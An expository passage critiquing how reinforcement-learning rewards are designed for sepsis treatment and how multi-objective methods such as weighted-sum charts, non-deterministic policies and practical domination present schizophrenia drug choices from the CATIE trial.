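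Wang and colleagues penalised a rise in SOFA eight times as heavily as Raghu and colleagues did, yet their policy would have given vasopressors to more patients than doctors did. In the first two hours after onset, it would have treated 14.1% of patients, compared with the doctors' 10.7%. It chose larger doses of two classes of vasopressor and smaller doses of a third, while its fluid volumes stayed close to the doctors'. These differences can't all be attributed to the reward, because Wang and colleagues also used different patients, two-hour windows and a different learning algorithm. To isolate the effect of the reward, researchers have to hold the rest constant, as two projects from 2026 did.

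### medR: mortality as the judge

In *MEDR*, Xu, Habib and colleagues (2026) took mortality out of the reward and instead used it to choose between candidate rewards. They argue that survival is too noisy a signal to learn from, and that a reward should depend only on what doctors know when they make the decision.

Their system, medR, starts by giving a large language model statistics on each measurement, including its correlation with death. The model selects the most useful measurements, and clinicians check the selection. It then writes several reward functions as computer code, all in the form

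r = γΦ(s′) − Φ(s) − λC(a)

where Φ is a health score, C(a) is a cost that rises with the dose and λ sets how much that cost matters. A measurement adds more to Φ the closer it is to a healthy value and the more recent it is. In a published sample for sepsis, the target for mean blood pressure is 75 mmHg, and a reading that is six hours old has 37% of the influence of a fresh one. Φ also shrinks as the stay goes on, to discourage needlessly long stays.

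Xu and colleagues compare the candidate rewards on three tests. A good reward should give higher totals to patients who survived with stable organ function, lower totals to patients whose measurements were out of date, and higher totals to patients who improved on small doses. The team discards any candidate that is Pareto-dominated on these tests and picks the one closest to the best possible result on all three.

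Ng, Harada and Russell's guarantee that certain hints are harmless protects only the reward to which the hint is added. The health score resembles such a hint, but without it the reward here contains only the penalty for doses. Over a whole stay, the health terms cancel except for the first and the last, so a policy earns credit for how healthy the patient looks at the end of the record, minus a penalty for every dose. Because the health score has a ceiling and the penalties keep adding up, the balance between them depends heavily on λ. The language model is also instructed to exclude measurements that are proxies for treatment, yet the sample reward includes SOFA.

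Xu and colleagues trained policies with different rewards on records of 7,501 sepsis patients, using the same type of learning algorithm each time, and estimated how each policy would score. Higher is better:

| Policy | Estimated score (95% interval) |
|---|---|
| Doctors' actual decisions | −54.5 (−55.5 to −53.5) |
| Reward for survival only | −45.3 (−46.5 to −44.0) |
| Reward for survival and physiology | −17.7 (−18.9 to −16.6) |
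| Reward for SOFA only | −13.1 (−14.0 to −12.2) |
| medR | −12.4 (−13.1 to −11.6) |

The intervals for medR and for SOFA alone overlap, so medR's elaborate construction may have added little in sepsis. The gap between these two and survival alone is much larger, but it depends on how the policies are scored. Xu and colleagues scored every policy with another reward function, written by a language model that took no part in the training. If that function mostly rewards good physiology, policies trained on physiology have an advantage. Their headline figure, a score 77.3% higher than the doctors', also doesn't show how many more patients would recover. Adding 100 points to every score would keep the policies in the same order but change the figure to 93%.

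### CN-PR: rewards learned from discharge summaries

Survival and blood chemistry leave out much of what doctors notice about a recovery. *Learning Preference-Based Objectives from Clinical Narratives for Dynamic Sepsis Treatment* introduced a method called CN-PR, which learns a reward from the summaries that doctors write when a hospital stay ends. Its developers used 25,370 intensive care stays. A language model read each summary and rated the stay from 1 to 5:

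- 1: an abrupt or early death that might have been avoidable
- 2: a death after a long or irreversible decline
- 3: survival with severe lasting harm or a near-terminal outlook
- 4: survival with partial recovery
- 5: survival with good recovery

On a sample of 150 summaries, the model agreed with three clinicians (0.910) about as well as they agreed with each other (0.917), where 1 is perfect agreement.

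The next step turns ratings into rewards. CN-PR pairs stays with different ratings and trains a neural network to give the better stay a higher total, R. The basic model is

P(stay i is better than stay j) = exp(Rᵢ) / [exp(Rᵢ) + exp(Rⱼ)]

so a lead of one point corresponds to a 73% probability of being the better stay. Pairs count for more when their ratings are further apart and when the summaries describe the sepsis treatment in detail. The network ends up with a reward for every combination of state and dose, so the finished policy doesn't need any notes at the bedside.

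The totals from this reward tracked recovery more closely than those from older rewards did, and mortality slightly less closely. These are the rank correlations:

| Reward | Days without organ support | Death | Vasopressor use | Condition at discharge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CN-PR | 0.48 | −0.57 | −0.30 | 0.59 |
| Survival only | 0.38 | −0.64 | −0.15 | 0.41 |
| SOFA and lactate | 0.30 | −0.63 | −0.08 | 0.40 |

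Some of the advantage comes from the design, because the last column measures where patients went after hospital and the language model's instructions include how to use discharge location in the rating.

The developers then trained one policy per reward, using the same algorithm and settings, and compared each policy's recommendations with the doses doctors had given. After adjustment for age, initial severity and other factors, each standard deviation of disagreement with the CN-PR policy was associated with about 62% higher odds of death, compared with about 65% for the policies trained on the two older rewards. Disagreement with the CN-PR policy had the strongest link to fewer days without organ support, slower recovery from shock and heavier treatment. In 4,404 patients from Amsterdam, the associations were weaker, but the policies ranked in the same order.

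None of this establishes that following the policy would help. If a policy recommends small doses, doctors will disagree with it most when they give large ones, which they do when patients are deteriorating. Adjusting for severity at the start doesn't account for later deterioration. The link between disagreement and heavier treatment may also be little more than arithmetic, since the larger the dose given, the further it is from a small recommended dose.

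CN-PR also moves value judgements into its rating instructions, under which a decision for hospice or comfort care strongly favours a rating of 3. A patient who chose comfort care and received it therefore counts as a poor outcome, although many seriously ill people say they would refuse burdensome treatment. The scale also ranks a prolonged death above an abrupt one. That ranking makes sense for judging whether doctors missed a chance to save someone, but a dying patient might prefer an abrupt death.

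### Why offline evaluation can't choose the reward

Researchers estimate the value of a new policy from old records. In importance sampling, they give more weight to stays in which doctors acted as the new policy would have. Each stay's weight is the probability of its sequence of treatments under the new policy divided by the probability of that sequence under the doctors' usual practice. Researchers multiply each stay's total reward by its weight and average the results.

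The calculation includes the total reward, so the estimate measures only how good a policy is under a reward that someone has already chosen. Even if a hospital knew exactly what both treatments would do for the example patient with a SOFA score of 8, Raghu and colleagues' formula would still favour one treatment and Wang and colleagues' the other. The CN-PR paper calls direct comparisons of this kind between policies trained on different rewards "ill-posed", and therefore compares outcomes instead.

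Judging every policy by 90-day survival would still mean choosing survival as the reward for the evaluation. With several outcomes, we could identify the best policy from the records only if one Pareto-dominated the others.

Estimates of a policy's value are unreliable even when everyone agrees on the reward. In Xu and colleagues' study, the medR policy's pair of doses matched the doctors' in about 28% of the steps for surviving patients. If agreement at each step were independent, only about three stays in a million would match the policy for ten steps in a row, so a few unusual patients can dominate the result. Peng and colleagues used a more stable method that combines importance sampling with predicted values. Their best policy still scored 5.03 or 5.72 depending on which predictions they used, compared with an estimated 3.76 for the doctors.

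Several groups offer a simpler check, a graph showing that mortality was lowest when doctors' doses matched the policy's. Raghu and colleagues found this pattern for patients with moderate SOFA scores but not for the sickest. Even where the pattern appears, it is weak evidence for the policy. Doctors reserve extreme doses for patients in the most danger, so a policy that recommended ordinary doses to everyone could produce the same graph.

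### Varying the reward on purpose

Researchers can't use offline evaluation to choose the reward, but they can show how much the choice matters with a sensitivity analysis, which Zhao wants treated as a primary result. Every available measure leaves something out. Mortality is sparse, and a reward for short stays can encourage premature discharge. Readers can't tell from a single policy, trained on one set of weights, how much such choices influenced it.

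In the example of two treatments, such an analysis could reveal that the preferred treatment changes when the penalty per SOFA point rises above 0.185, with Raghu and colleagues' other constants fixed. They used 0.125. Rounding this up to 0.2 would have reversed the choice, and nothing in the paper suggests that 0.125 is that accurate.

For a whole policy, researchers would train the same algorithm on the same records many times, varying the penalties for SOFA and lactate, the final reward and the discount. They would then count how many patients get a different recommendation, and report the count for the sickest patients separately. They would also need to repeat the training with identical rewards, because neural networks trained twice on the same data can disagree. If two runs with the same rewards differ for 15% of patients, a 16% difference between runs with different rewards would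 mean the reward hardly matters, while a 40% difference would mean it matters a great deal.

Zhao doesn't carry out such a test but says a study should report every component of the reward, who chose it, and the evidence linking any proxy to a benefit for patients. Where people disagree about the trade-off, Zhao prefers showing the range of Pareto-optimal policies to using a single weighted score. Learning a reward from language doesn't remove the need for this, because someone still has to trace each term back to a person's stated goal.

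A sensitivity analysis can identify the patients for whom the weights matter, but not which weights are right for them. Designers can leave that decision to clinicians by building policies with adjustable weights. Zhao would make absolute clinical prohibitions hard limits rather than weighted penalties, since a program may violate a prohibition despite a very large penalty if the expected reward is high enough.

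## Schizophrenia drugs: showing which preferences each treatment suits

Antipsychotic drugs relieve hallucinations, delusions and other symptoms of schizophrenia, but many also cause weight gain. Patients choosing between them can usually take part in the decision, unlike most people with severe sepsis. A clinic could ask how much weight control matters to the patient, set δ from the answer and let a program compute the best drug. But a patient who sees only the final recommendation can't know whether a slightly different answer would have changed it, or whether the same drug would have been best for almost any answer.

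*Inverse Preference Elicitation for Dynamic Treatment Regimes*, a 2010 conference paper by Lizotte, Bowling and Murphy, presented a method that doesn't require patients to name a weight before they know their options. A program finds the best drug for every δ from 0 to 1, and a chart shows the range of δ in which each drug is best. Lizotte and colleagues gave the full method in their 2012 paper.

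### A trial that randomised patients twice

The data come from the Clinical Antipsychotic Trials of Intervention Effectiveness (CATIE), an 18-month study of 1,460 patients sponsored by the US National Institute of Mental Health (NIMH). In the first phase, researchers randomly assigned most patients to olanzapine, risperidone, quetiapine, ziprasidone or perphenazine. According to an overview of the trial, *What CATIE found* (2008), perphenazine represented the older generation of antipsychotics. Patients who had tardive dyskinesia, a movement disorder that antipsychotics can cause, were not eligible for perphenazine.

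At each monthly visit, patients could stop their first drug and move to a second phase. Those who stopped because the drug had failed to control their symptoms had a 50% chance of getting clozapine and otherwise got olanzapine, risperidone or quetiapine. Those who stopped because of unacceptable side effects got olanzapine, risperidone, quetiapine or ziprasidone. Patients in both groups were assigned drugs at random, so the analysis avoids the main difficulty with the sepsis records, where sicker patients received larger doses. The two groups differ, and Lizotte and colleagues estimated separate values for each.

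The main outcome in the trial's first phase was a single measure, whether patients stopped their drug for any reason. Psychiatric Times' *CATIE Phase I Helps Clinicians Tailor Schizophrenia Treatment* describes this measure as reflecting what clinicians and patients thought of both efficacy and tolerability, so each decision to stop already included somebody's trade-off between the two. Patients stayed on olanzapine longest, although it caused significant weight gain. A new patient who minds weight gain more than the trial's participants did can't tell from this result whether olanzapine is a good choice, because that requires an analysis that keeps the outcomes separate.

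### Percentiles and exchange rates

Lizotte and colleagues analysed three outcomes, each measured at the end of a patient's time in the study:

- symptoms, on the Positive and Negative Syndrome Scale (PANSS), where higher scores are worse
- body mass index (BMI), where they also treated higher values as worse
- quality of life, on a scale that covers relationships, work, emotional state and daily activities

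PANSS symptom scores, BMI and quality of life are measured in different units, so the researchers converted each one to a percentile among the trial's patients at the start. A patient whose final PANSS score would have been at the 30th percentile at the start gets 100 − 30, or 70 points, for symptoms. The BMI percentile is also subtracted from 100, but the quality-of-life percentile is not, because higher is already better.

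A weight has meaning only once these units are fixed. With weight 1 − δ on symptoms and δ on BMI, one point of weight control is worth δ/(1 − δ) points of symptom relief. At δ = 0.5 the two are worth the same, and at δ = 0.75 a patient would give up three points of symptom relief for one point of weight control.

Suppose the best drug changes from olanzapine to ziprasidone at δ = 0.6, where the exchange rate is 1.5. If an analyst doubles all the weight-control scores, the switch moves to δ = 0.43. If the analyst multiplies them by 50, it moves to 0.03, and ziprasidone fills 97% of the chart, although neither the drugs nor anyone's preferences have changed. Lizotte and colleagues tried the factor of 50 in their analysis of patients who had stopped their first drug because of side effects. The same three drugs remained in the same order, but two of them were best only in a narrow range of δ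 near zero. An analyst who tested only a few values of δ might have missed risperidone, the middle drug.

The number of patients a drug suits depends on where patients' own weights lie, which nobody measured in this analysis, so we can't infer it from the width of the drug's range.

Using percentiles also changes the relative size of gains and losses. If 10% of patients entered the trial with a BMI between 29 and 31, and 1% with a BMI between 45 and 47, a patient whose BMI rises from 29 to 31 loses 10 points, while one whose BMI rises from 45 to 47 loses only 1. The extra weight may do the most harm to a very heavy patient, and no choice of δ corrects for that.

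### Solving for every weight at once

Trying every δ separately is impossible, because there are infinitely many. The method gets around this by using the simple form of the weighted sum. Lizotte and colleagues illustrate it with four treatments at the last stage of care, scored here from 0 to 1 on each objective:

| Treatment | Score on first objective | Score on second objective | Best when δ is |
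|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.8 | 0.2 | below 0.43 |
| 2 | 0.5 | 0.6 | 0.43 to 0.75 |
| 3 | 0.2 | 0.7 | above 0.75 |
| 4 | 0.3 | 0.4 | never |

Plotted against δ, each treatment's value is a straight line from its first score to its second. The best available value follows whichever line is highest, so it is piecewise linear, meaning it is made of straight segments. It falls from 0.80 to 0.54 along the line for treatment 1, rises to 0.58 along the line for treatment 2, and ends at 0.70 on the line for treatment 3. The program only has to store δ and the value at the two ends and the two bends, which are known as knots, and finding them takes about as long as sorting a list.

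For the previous stage, the program averages these best values over the states a patient might reach next. If an earlier drug is equally likely to lead to the state in the table or to another state whose value bends only at δ = 0.5, the average is also piecewise linear, with bends at 0.43, 0.5 and 0.75. The program calculates the average at those three points and the two ends of δ's range, then adds any immediate reward, which gives the earlier drug's value for every δ. It then compares the earlier drugs segment by segment and records any new points where the best one changes.

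At an earlier stage, a drug can be best over two separate ranges of δ. Suppose drug X leaves a choice between two later treatments, one scoring 0.8 and 0.1 on the two objectives and the other 0.1 and 0.8, while drug Y leads to 0.5 on both. Drug X is best below δ = 0.43 and above δ = 0.57, and drug Y is best in between. Drug X suits patients with strong preferences either way because they can then choose the later treatment that matches their preference.

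### Why regression estimates can bend the wrong way

Taking the highest of several straight lines at each point gives a convex function, meaning one that can only bend upwards. An average of convex functions is also convex, so if the analyst knew the true probability of reaching each state, every drug's value would be convex in δ at every stage.

A trial has too few patients to estimate those probabilities for every possible symptom score, so Lizotte and colleagues use regression instead. They follow the backward calculation from the first section and repeat the fit to first-stage symptoms at every knot. A regression prediction is a weighted sum of the patients' values, but some of the weights can be negative.

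Three patients are enough to show this. If their symptom percentiles are 20, 50 and 80, a straight-line fit predicts the value at 80 as a weighted sum of their values, with weights of −1/6, 1/3 and 5/6. Because the first weight is negative, the prediction bends downwards wherever the first patient's value bends upwards and the others' don't. The true value can't bend downwards, so any such bend comes from the regression and isn't evidence about patients' preferences.

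This ruled out the existing software. An algorithm published by Barrett and Narayanan in 2008, like related methods for planning under uncertainty, represents a value as the highest of a set of lines, which can never have a downward bend. Storing the value at every knot avoids the problem because it works for any piecewise-linear function.

The number of knots could still become unmanageable, since each patient can contribute new ones and each earlier stage multiplies them. Lizotte, Bowling and Murphy (2010), in *Efficient Reinforcement Learning with Multiple Reward Functions for Randomized Controlled Trial Analysis*, tested this on 1,000 simulated trials with 1,290 patients, three treatments and three stages. A first-stage value could in theory have had about 15 million knots, but the median was 3,160, and the calculation took about six seconds.

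### Three objectives on a triangle

With three objectives, the weights still add up to 1, so every combination corresponds to a point in a triangle. Each corner puts all the weight on one outcome, and the centre weights all three equally. In Lizotte and colleagues' charts for CATIE, BMI is at the top, symptoms at the bottom left and quality of life at the bottom right. Moving along a horizontal line changes the balance between symptoms and quality of life without changing the weight on BMI. Along the left edge, quality of life has zero weight, and the results match those of the two-objective analysis.

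The calculation follows the same steps, except that the best treatment now changes along lines instead of at points. These lines cut the triangle into regions, and the program divides the triangle into smaller ones on which every value is flat or evenly sloped. The finished chart leaves out the values and marks each region with its best drug. A fourth objective would require a solid figure instead of a triangle, and Lizotte and colleagues did not settle how to handle the computation.

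### What the charts showed

With symptoms and BMI as the only objectives, the analysis gave these results:

| Decision | Best on symptoms alone (δ = 0) | Best on BMI alone (δ = 1) | Never best |
|---|---|---|---|
| On entering the trial | Olanzapine | Ziprasidone | Perphenazine, quetiapine |
| After a first drug that didn't control symptoms | Clozapine | Olanzapine, risperidone or quetiapine | None |
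| After a first drug with unacceptable side effects | Olanzapine, or risperidone if symptoms were mild | Ziprasidone | Quetiapine |

Lizotte and colleagues had data on few patients who entered the second phase because their first drug hadn't worked, so they combined the three alternatives to clozapine into one option. Clozapine was the better choice for mild, moderate and severe symptoms unless the patient put a great deal of weight on BMI. Doctors usually keep clozapine as a last resort because it is much more toxic than the others. Toxicity was not one of the objectives, so a patient worried about it would need more information than this chart provides.

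For patients with average symptoms who had stopped a drug because of side effects, the best choice usually depended on the weight given to BMI, not on how the remaining weight was split between symptoms and quality of life. Lizotte and colleagues suspect that this is because controlling symptoms also improves quality of life. If so, a clinician could ask about weight gain first and often skip the harder question of how symptoms compare with quality of life. The split did matter on entry to the trial, where ziprasidone was best over a wider range of BMI weights when weight shifted from symptoms to quality of life.

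Lizotte and colleagues call a treatment globally dominated when it isn't best for any patient state under any weighting of the objectives. They suggest that hospitals could use this to decide which drugs to stock. In the first-phase analysis with two objectives, perphenazine and quetiapine were globally dominated. With quality of life as a third objective, none of the first-phase drugs were. A hospital that dropped perphenazine after the first analysis would therefore have had reason to restock it after the second.

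Perphenazine could be excluded despite performing nearly as well as the other drugs, because a drug that comes a close second at every δ is never best. This is compatible with the trial's main finding, reported by NIMH, that this older and cheaper drug generally performed as well as the four newer ones. If perphenazine trailed the best drug by one percentile point at every δ, a patient might reasonably prefer it for its price, which the analysis ignored.

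### Near a boundary

A patient whose δ is close to a switch point learns that two drugs are about equally good by the patient's own weights. In the example with four treatments, someone at δ = 0.45 values treatment 1 at 0.530 and treatment 2 at 0.545. Lizotte and colleagues suggest that a patient in this position could choose based on other factors, such as cost or how often they have to take the drug.

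But the two treatments differ greatly. Treatment 1 scores 0.8 and 0.2 on the two objectives, while treatment 2 scores 0.5 and 0.6. A chart of ranges doesn't show these scores, and a patient who is unsure of their δ would benefit from seeing them before choosing by price.

The boundary's position is also uncertain. The 2012 analysis gives no margins of error for its values or recommendations and doesn't correct for bias from missing data, although earlier work on the same trial had done both. The clozapine chart is probably the least certain because the groups were small. MDedge's *Which antipsychotic do I choose next?* reports 49 patients on clozapine and 50 on the three alternatives combined.

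Suppose clozapine leads by 15 percentile points on symptoms and trails by 5 on BMI. The recommendation then switches away from clozapine at δ = 15/(15 + 5), or 0.75. If symptom scores vary between patients with a standard deviation of 25 points, groups of this size give a 95% interval for the symptom lead of roughly 5 to 25 points. The switch could then lie anywhere from 0.50 to 0.83, even if the difference in BMI were known exactly. A patient at δ = 0.6 would see clozapine recommended without being told that the data could also support the alternatives.

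For the second phase, an analyst could resample the patients many times, recalculate the switch point each time and shade the band in which it usually falls. The first phase is harder because its values depend on choosing the best second drug for each patient. When two drugs are nearly tied, a small change in the data can reverse that choice, so ordinary margins of error aren't valid. Lizotte and colleagues note that the specialised methods take a lot of computing even for a single reward, let alone for every δ.

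Missing data could also shift a boundary in one direction. Each patient's outcomes are taken from the end of their time in the study, so someone who leaves after two months has had less time to gain weight than someone who stays for eighteen. A drug that people quickly stop taking could look good on BMI for that reason alone.

### Moderate drugs and readable charts

A weighted sum can rule out a middling treatment that some patients would choose, as the first section showed with drug C. Lizotte and Laber (2016), in *Multi-Objective Markov Decision Processes for Data-Driven Decision Support*, found this in CATIE. They applied the 2012 method to the first phase again, this time letting the recommendation depend on a patient's BMI as well as their symptoms. For many patients, the only drugs that were best at any δ were olanzapine, which did better on symptoms, and ziprasidone, which did better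 on BMI. On average, the method kept 2.26 of the five drugs per patient. Lizotte and Laber think it too readily discards drugs with moderate results on both outcomes.

The 2012 paper argues that the weighted sum is easier to compute and also easier to interpret, because more flexible preferences have no single exchange rate to put on a chart. That is a fair reason to use a weighted sum in the calculation, but it doesn't justify hiding the moderate drugs from patients. A clinic could list every drug's expected outcomes beside the chart.

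Lizotte and colleagues say the chart shows "easily and intuitively" which preferences fit each treatment, but they report no test with patients or clinicians, so it is unclear whether patients could use it. To find their place on the chart, patients need to know how many percentile points of symptoms they would trade for one of BMI. Few people think about their health in those terms, and patients may mistake δ = 0.5 for a neutral midpoint when it is only a result of the scaling.

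A sentence might work better than a chart. In their conference poster *Efficient RL with Multiple Reward Functions for Randomized Clinical Trial Analysis*, Lizotte, Bowling and Murphy suggest telling a patient to take a certain treatment if they "would trade up to 7 points of symptom reduction" for one point of better functioning. This turns a boundary at δ = 0.875 into a trade-off a patient can consider. But "up to 7" is ambiguous. A patient willing to give up 10 points could conclude that the treatment suits them, because they would also give up 7, or that it doesn't, because 10 is over the limit.

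Researchers could settle this fairly cheaply by randomly assigning patients to see the chart, the sentence or a plain table of expected outcomes, then asking which drug would suit someone with a stated preference. Wrong answers would show which format misleads people. The researchers could also ask patients to choose a drug for themselves, then ask again two weeks later to see which format produces the most consistent choices.

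### One weight for the whole course

The first-phase charts also rely on the assumption that a patient's δ never changes. Lizotte and Laber doubt that this holds in clinical use, because experience with one drug may change what a patient wants from the next. Their own method does not make this assumption.

The second-phase charts don't have this problem because the model includes no decisions after that phase. A patient whose priorities have changed can read off the best drug at their new δ. But a new patient who expects to mind weight gain more in a year won't find a point on the first-phase chart that represents both their current and future preferences.

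## Schizophrenia drugs again: allowing preferences to change between visits

The program behind the charts calculates the value of olanzapine as a first drug at δ = 0.2 by assuming that the patient will later take whichever second drug is best at the same δ. If the patient gains 10 kg and δ rises to 0.7, they may well want a different second drug. The value that led them to choose olanzapine would then be based on a second drug they no longer intend to take.

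### A two-stage example

Suppose a patient can start with treatment X or treatment Y, and each leaves two options for the next visit. Each pair below gives the final scores for symptoms and side effects, in that order, out of 10, where higher is better.

| First treatment | Options at the next visit | Value if δ stays at 0.1 | Value if δ becomes 0.7 |
|---|---|---|---|
| X | (8, 2) or (7, 3) | 7.4 | 4.2 |
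| Y | (7, 2) or (3, 9) | 6.5 | 7.2 |

If δ stays at 0.1, the patient will follow X with (8, 2), worth 0.9 × 8 + 0.1 × 2 = 7.4. The best option after Y is (7, 2), worth 6.5. X is the better start at every fixed δ below 0.42, so a chart would place this patient well away from any boundary. But if δ rises to 0.7 before the next visit, the best option after X is worth 4.2, while the best after Y is (3, 9), worth 7.2.

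Starting with Y therefore loses 0.9 if δ stays the same and gains 3.0 if it rises. If p is the chance of a rise, Y is the better start when 3.0p is greater than 0.9(1 − p), or when p is above about 23%.

This threshold depends on counting a point of value at δ = 0.1 as equal to a point at δ = 0.7, but the points are comparable only because of the convention that the weights add up to 1. Measured in symptom points, Y is 1 point worse than X at δ = 0.1 and 10 points better at δ = 0.7, and the threshold falls to 9%. Measured in side-effect points, Y is 9 points worse at δ = 0.1 and 4.3 points better at δ = 0.7, and the threshold rises to 68%. The patient would make the same choice at each visit under all three measures, so we can't tell from those choices which measure is right. The calculation also assumes that δ is equally likely to rise after X and after Y, although a bad experience with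 X could raise it.

Lizotte and Laber's program removes inferior treatments at each visit and lets the patient choose from the rest according to their preferences that day, so there is no need to estimate p or pick a measure. The idea extends earlier work by Laber and colleagues, who describe it as a process with two actors, a "screener" and a "decision maker". They intended it for patients whose preferences differ or change, and for those who can't or won't say what they prefer.

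### Policies that leave a choice

*Non-Deterministic Policies in Markovian Decision Processes* (Milani Fard and Pineau, 2014; first published in 2011) introduced policies that give a set of acceptable treatments for each state, instead of just one, and let the user pick. The program makes no assumption about how the user will pick, so "non-deterministic" doesn't mean random here.

Milani Fard and Pineau had a single reward, so they could guarantee a minimum result. They call a policy ε-optimal if, from every state, even a user who always picks the worst allowed treatment can expect at least 1 − ε of the best achievable total. Suppose the best plan earns 50 points at each of two visits and ε = 0.05, so the total must be at least 95. A second-choice drug at the first visit lowers the total by 4 points, and another at the second visit lowers it by 2. The program can allow either drug but not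 both, because a user who picked both would get 94. A program that checked each drug by assuming the best choices at all later visits would wrongly allow both.

They applied the method to a trial of more than 4,000 people with depression, with remission as the reward. At the second step of treatment, setting ε to 0 gave one treatment for each of four levels of severity. Setting it to 0.02 gave two to four treatments for each level, so near-ties were common.

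To see whether people choose well from such sets, Milani Fard and Pineau used an online game, since a study with doctors would have been costly. Players clicked on words to move between Wikipedia pages and tried to reach pages that contained a target word. For three of the four targets reported, players who saw the program's suggestions did significantly better than unaided players and also outscored the program playing alone. With "marriage" as the target, the averages were 2.63 hits with suggestions, 1.94 without and 1.88 for the program. For the fourth target, the program played poorly and its suggestions made no clear difference. But the players were told what counted as success, whereas a patient with competing objectives has to decide that first.

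### Working backwards with sets

With several objectives, the program can't rank treatments by one total, so it needs another way to rule them out. Laber and colleagues ask clinicians for the smallest difference in each outcome that would justify changing a patient's treatment, all else equal, and write this clinically meaningful difference as Δ. Clinicians can set it for symptoms without mentioning weight gain. With two treatments, the rule recommends only one if that treatment is meaningfully better on at least one outcome and not meaningfully worse on the other. Otherwise it recommends both.

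The rule can therefore offer both treatments either because their effects are nearly the same or because each is much better on a different outcome, and a clinic would need to tell the patient which reason applies.

Lizotte and Laber extended the method to any number of treatments and visits. For two visits, it works like this:

1. For the last visit, the program predicts each outcome separately under each treatment and removes the treatments that fail the test. The rest form the patient's set.
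2. The program picks one possible later policy, which gives every patient a treatment from their set.
3. It predicts the patients' outcomes under that policy and regresses them on earlier history and first treatment. Each first treatment now has one score per objective.
4. It repeats steps 2 and 3 for the other later policies, so each first treatment collects many possible results.
5. It keeps a first treatment if at least one of its possible results is not dominated by any result of another first treatment.

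In the two-stage example, the program keeps both X and Y because X can lead to (8, 2), Y can lead to (3, 9), and no available result dominates either of these results. The program never uses δ, so the patient can choose by δ = 0.1 now and δ = 0.7 later.

Lizotte and Laber also offer a stricter version of step 5, which keeps a first treatment only if it passes under every later policy. This protects patients who might choose badly later. It would remove Y, because X followed by (8, 2) gives better symptom relief than Y followed by (7, 2), with no worse side effects. Yet Y is the better start for a patient whose δ will rise to 0.7. Lizotte and Laber call treatments that pass this test safe even if preferences change, but this means only that the patient won't end up with a dominated result. A patient who starts with X and then moves to δ = 0.7 can still do no better than an option worth 4.2.

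### Keeping the number of later policies manageable

Lizotte and Laber make step 4 feasible by considering only policies that choose treatments by a weighted score of each patient's recorded features. Without this restriction, if 100 patients have two allowed treatments each, there are 2¹⁰⁰ ways to assign them, or about 10³⁰. With the restriction, and with BMI as the only feature, a policy is a single cut-off, with one treatment above it and the other below. For 100 patients with different BMIs, only 200 of these policies exist.

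Lizotte and Laber argue that the excluded policies aren't worth considering. Many would give nearly identical patients different drugs for no apparent reason, and the regression could not have produced them from any single reward. With n patients, k treatments and d features in the regression, at most nᵈ × k²ᵈ policies remain. That number grows manageably with the number of patients but steeply with the number of features, and each extra visit multiplies the work.

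This restriction made the calculation possible in CATIE, the trial that randomised schizophrenia patients twice. It cut the number of later policies from more than 10¹²⁴ to 1,213 for patients who had stopped their first drug because of side effects, and from 1,048,576 to 98 for those whose first drug hadn't controlled their symptoms. Standard software found the remaining policies in under a minute.

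The restriction is harder to defend when a patient's later δ depends on something unrecorded, such as how distressing they found the weight gain. Their choice of a second drug may then not follow a simple rule based on symptoms and BMI.

### What each test discards

Lizotte and Laber use four treatments at a single visit to show how much the choice of test affects which treatments are removed. Each pair gives a treatment's scores on two objectives. The last column uses practical domination, their version of the test based on meaningful differences, with Δ = 0.5 on both objectives.

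| Treatment | Weighted sum | Pareto dominance | Practical domination |
|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 9) | Keeps | Keeps | Keeps |
| (9, 1) | Keeps | Keeps | Keeps |
| (4.9, 4.9) | Discards | Keeps | Keeps |
| (4.6, 4.6) | Discards | Discards | Keeps |

At every δ, either (1, 9) or (9, 1) is worth at least 5, so a weighted sum never selects (4.9, 4.9), just as it never selected the moderate drug C in the first section. Pareto dominance discards only (4.6, 4.6), which is slightly worse than (4.9, 4.9) on both objectives. But a patient may not notice a difference of 0.3, and may be allergic to the better drug or unable to afford it.

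Under practical domination, one treatment removes another if it is better by more than Δ on at least one objective and not worse by more than Δ on any. This keeps (4.6, 4.6) but would remove a treatment scoring (2, 5.2), which Pareto dominance would keep. Compared with (4.9, 4.9), that treatment gains 0.3 on one objective and loses 2.9 on the other, which Lizotte and Laber consider a poor exchange for almost anyone.

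The test still contains a judgement about trade-offs, even though nobody has to state a weight. With Δ = 0.5, it removes a treatment scoring (4.4, 5.4) if another scores (5, 5). A patient with δ = 0.9 values these at 5.3 and 5.0, so would prefer the one that was removed.

Practical domination can also be inconsistent. Suppose three treatments score (4.9, 4.9), (3, 5.2) and (1.8, 5.6), again with Δ = 0.5. Under the test, (4.9, 4.9) removes (3, 5.2), and (3, 5.2) removes (1.8, 5.6). But (4.9, 4.9) doesn't remove (1.8, 5.6), because it is worse by 0.7 on the second objective. A clinic that stocked only (4.9, 4.9) and (1.8, 5.6) would offer both. If it also stocked (3, 5.2), it would offer only (4.9, 4.9), so adding a drug would leave patients with fewer choices.

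Lizotte and Laber describe this as a problem for plans with more than two visits, but their example has only one visit. The problem arises because there is a third treatment, and they note that it doesn't occur with only two. More visits can extend the problem to earlier decisions, since the treatments removed at a late visit determine which later policies the program considers at earlier ones. With three objectives, the test can even remove every treatment. This happens if treatments score (5, 5, 5), (6, 4.5, 4.5) and (5.5, 5.5, 4), with Δ = 0.5 throughout, because each is removed by comparison with another in a cycle.

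To fix this, Lizotte and Laber introduced strong practical domination. One treatment removes another only if it is at least as good on every objective and better by more than Δ on at least one. This gives a consistent order, so adding a drug can't make the others disappear in this way. But the rule keeps treatments like (2, 5.2), so Lizotte and Laber suggest attaching a warning to them.

### The schizophrenia trial, analysed again

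Laber and colleagues first tried the method on CATIE, grouping the drugs so that each decision had two options. They set Δ at 5 percentile points for both symptoms and BMI. In the group that had stopped a drug because of side effects, olanzapine did about 6.5 points better than the other drugs on symptoms and about 8 points worse on BMI. The rule recommended both options for all 295 patients.

The results were more decisive for the 56 patients whose first drug had not controlled their symptoms. Clozapine scored about 19 points better on symptoms and about 2 points worse on BMI, and the rule recommended it alone for most of these patients. It recommended both options for roughly the leanest quarter, because clozapine's predicted disadvantage on BMI was more than 5 points for them.

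These sets do not reflect uncertainty in the estimates. For a patient with average symptoms, the published standard error gives a 95% interval of roughly 0 to 13 points for olanzapine's advantage on symptoms. If the true advantage were 4 points, it would no longer count as meaningful, and the rule would drop olanzapine because of its effect on BMI.

Lizotte and Laber returned to the first phase with all five drugs as separate options and Δ = 2.5. They counted how many drugs each test kept, on average, across the patient states in the data:

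| Test | Drugs kept, out of 5 | States where the test removed at least one drug |
|---|---|---|
| Weighted sum with one fixed δ | 2.26 | 100% |
| Pareto dominance | 4.14 | 68% |
| Strong practical domination, also removing drugs with a warning | 4.30 | 55% |
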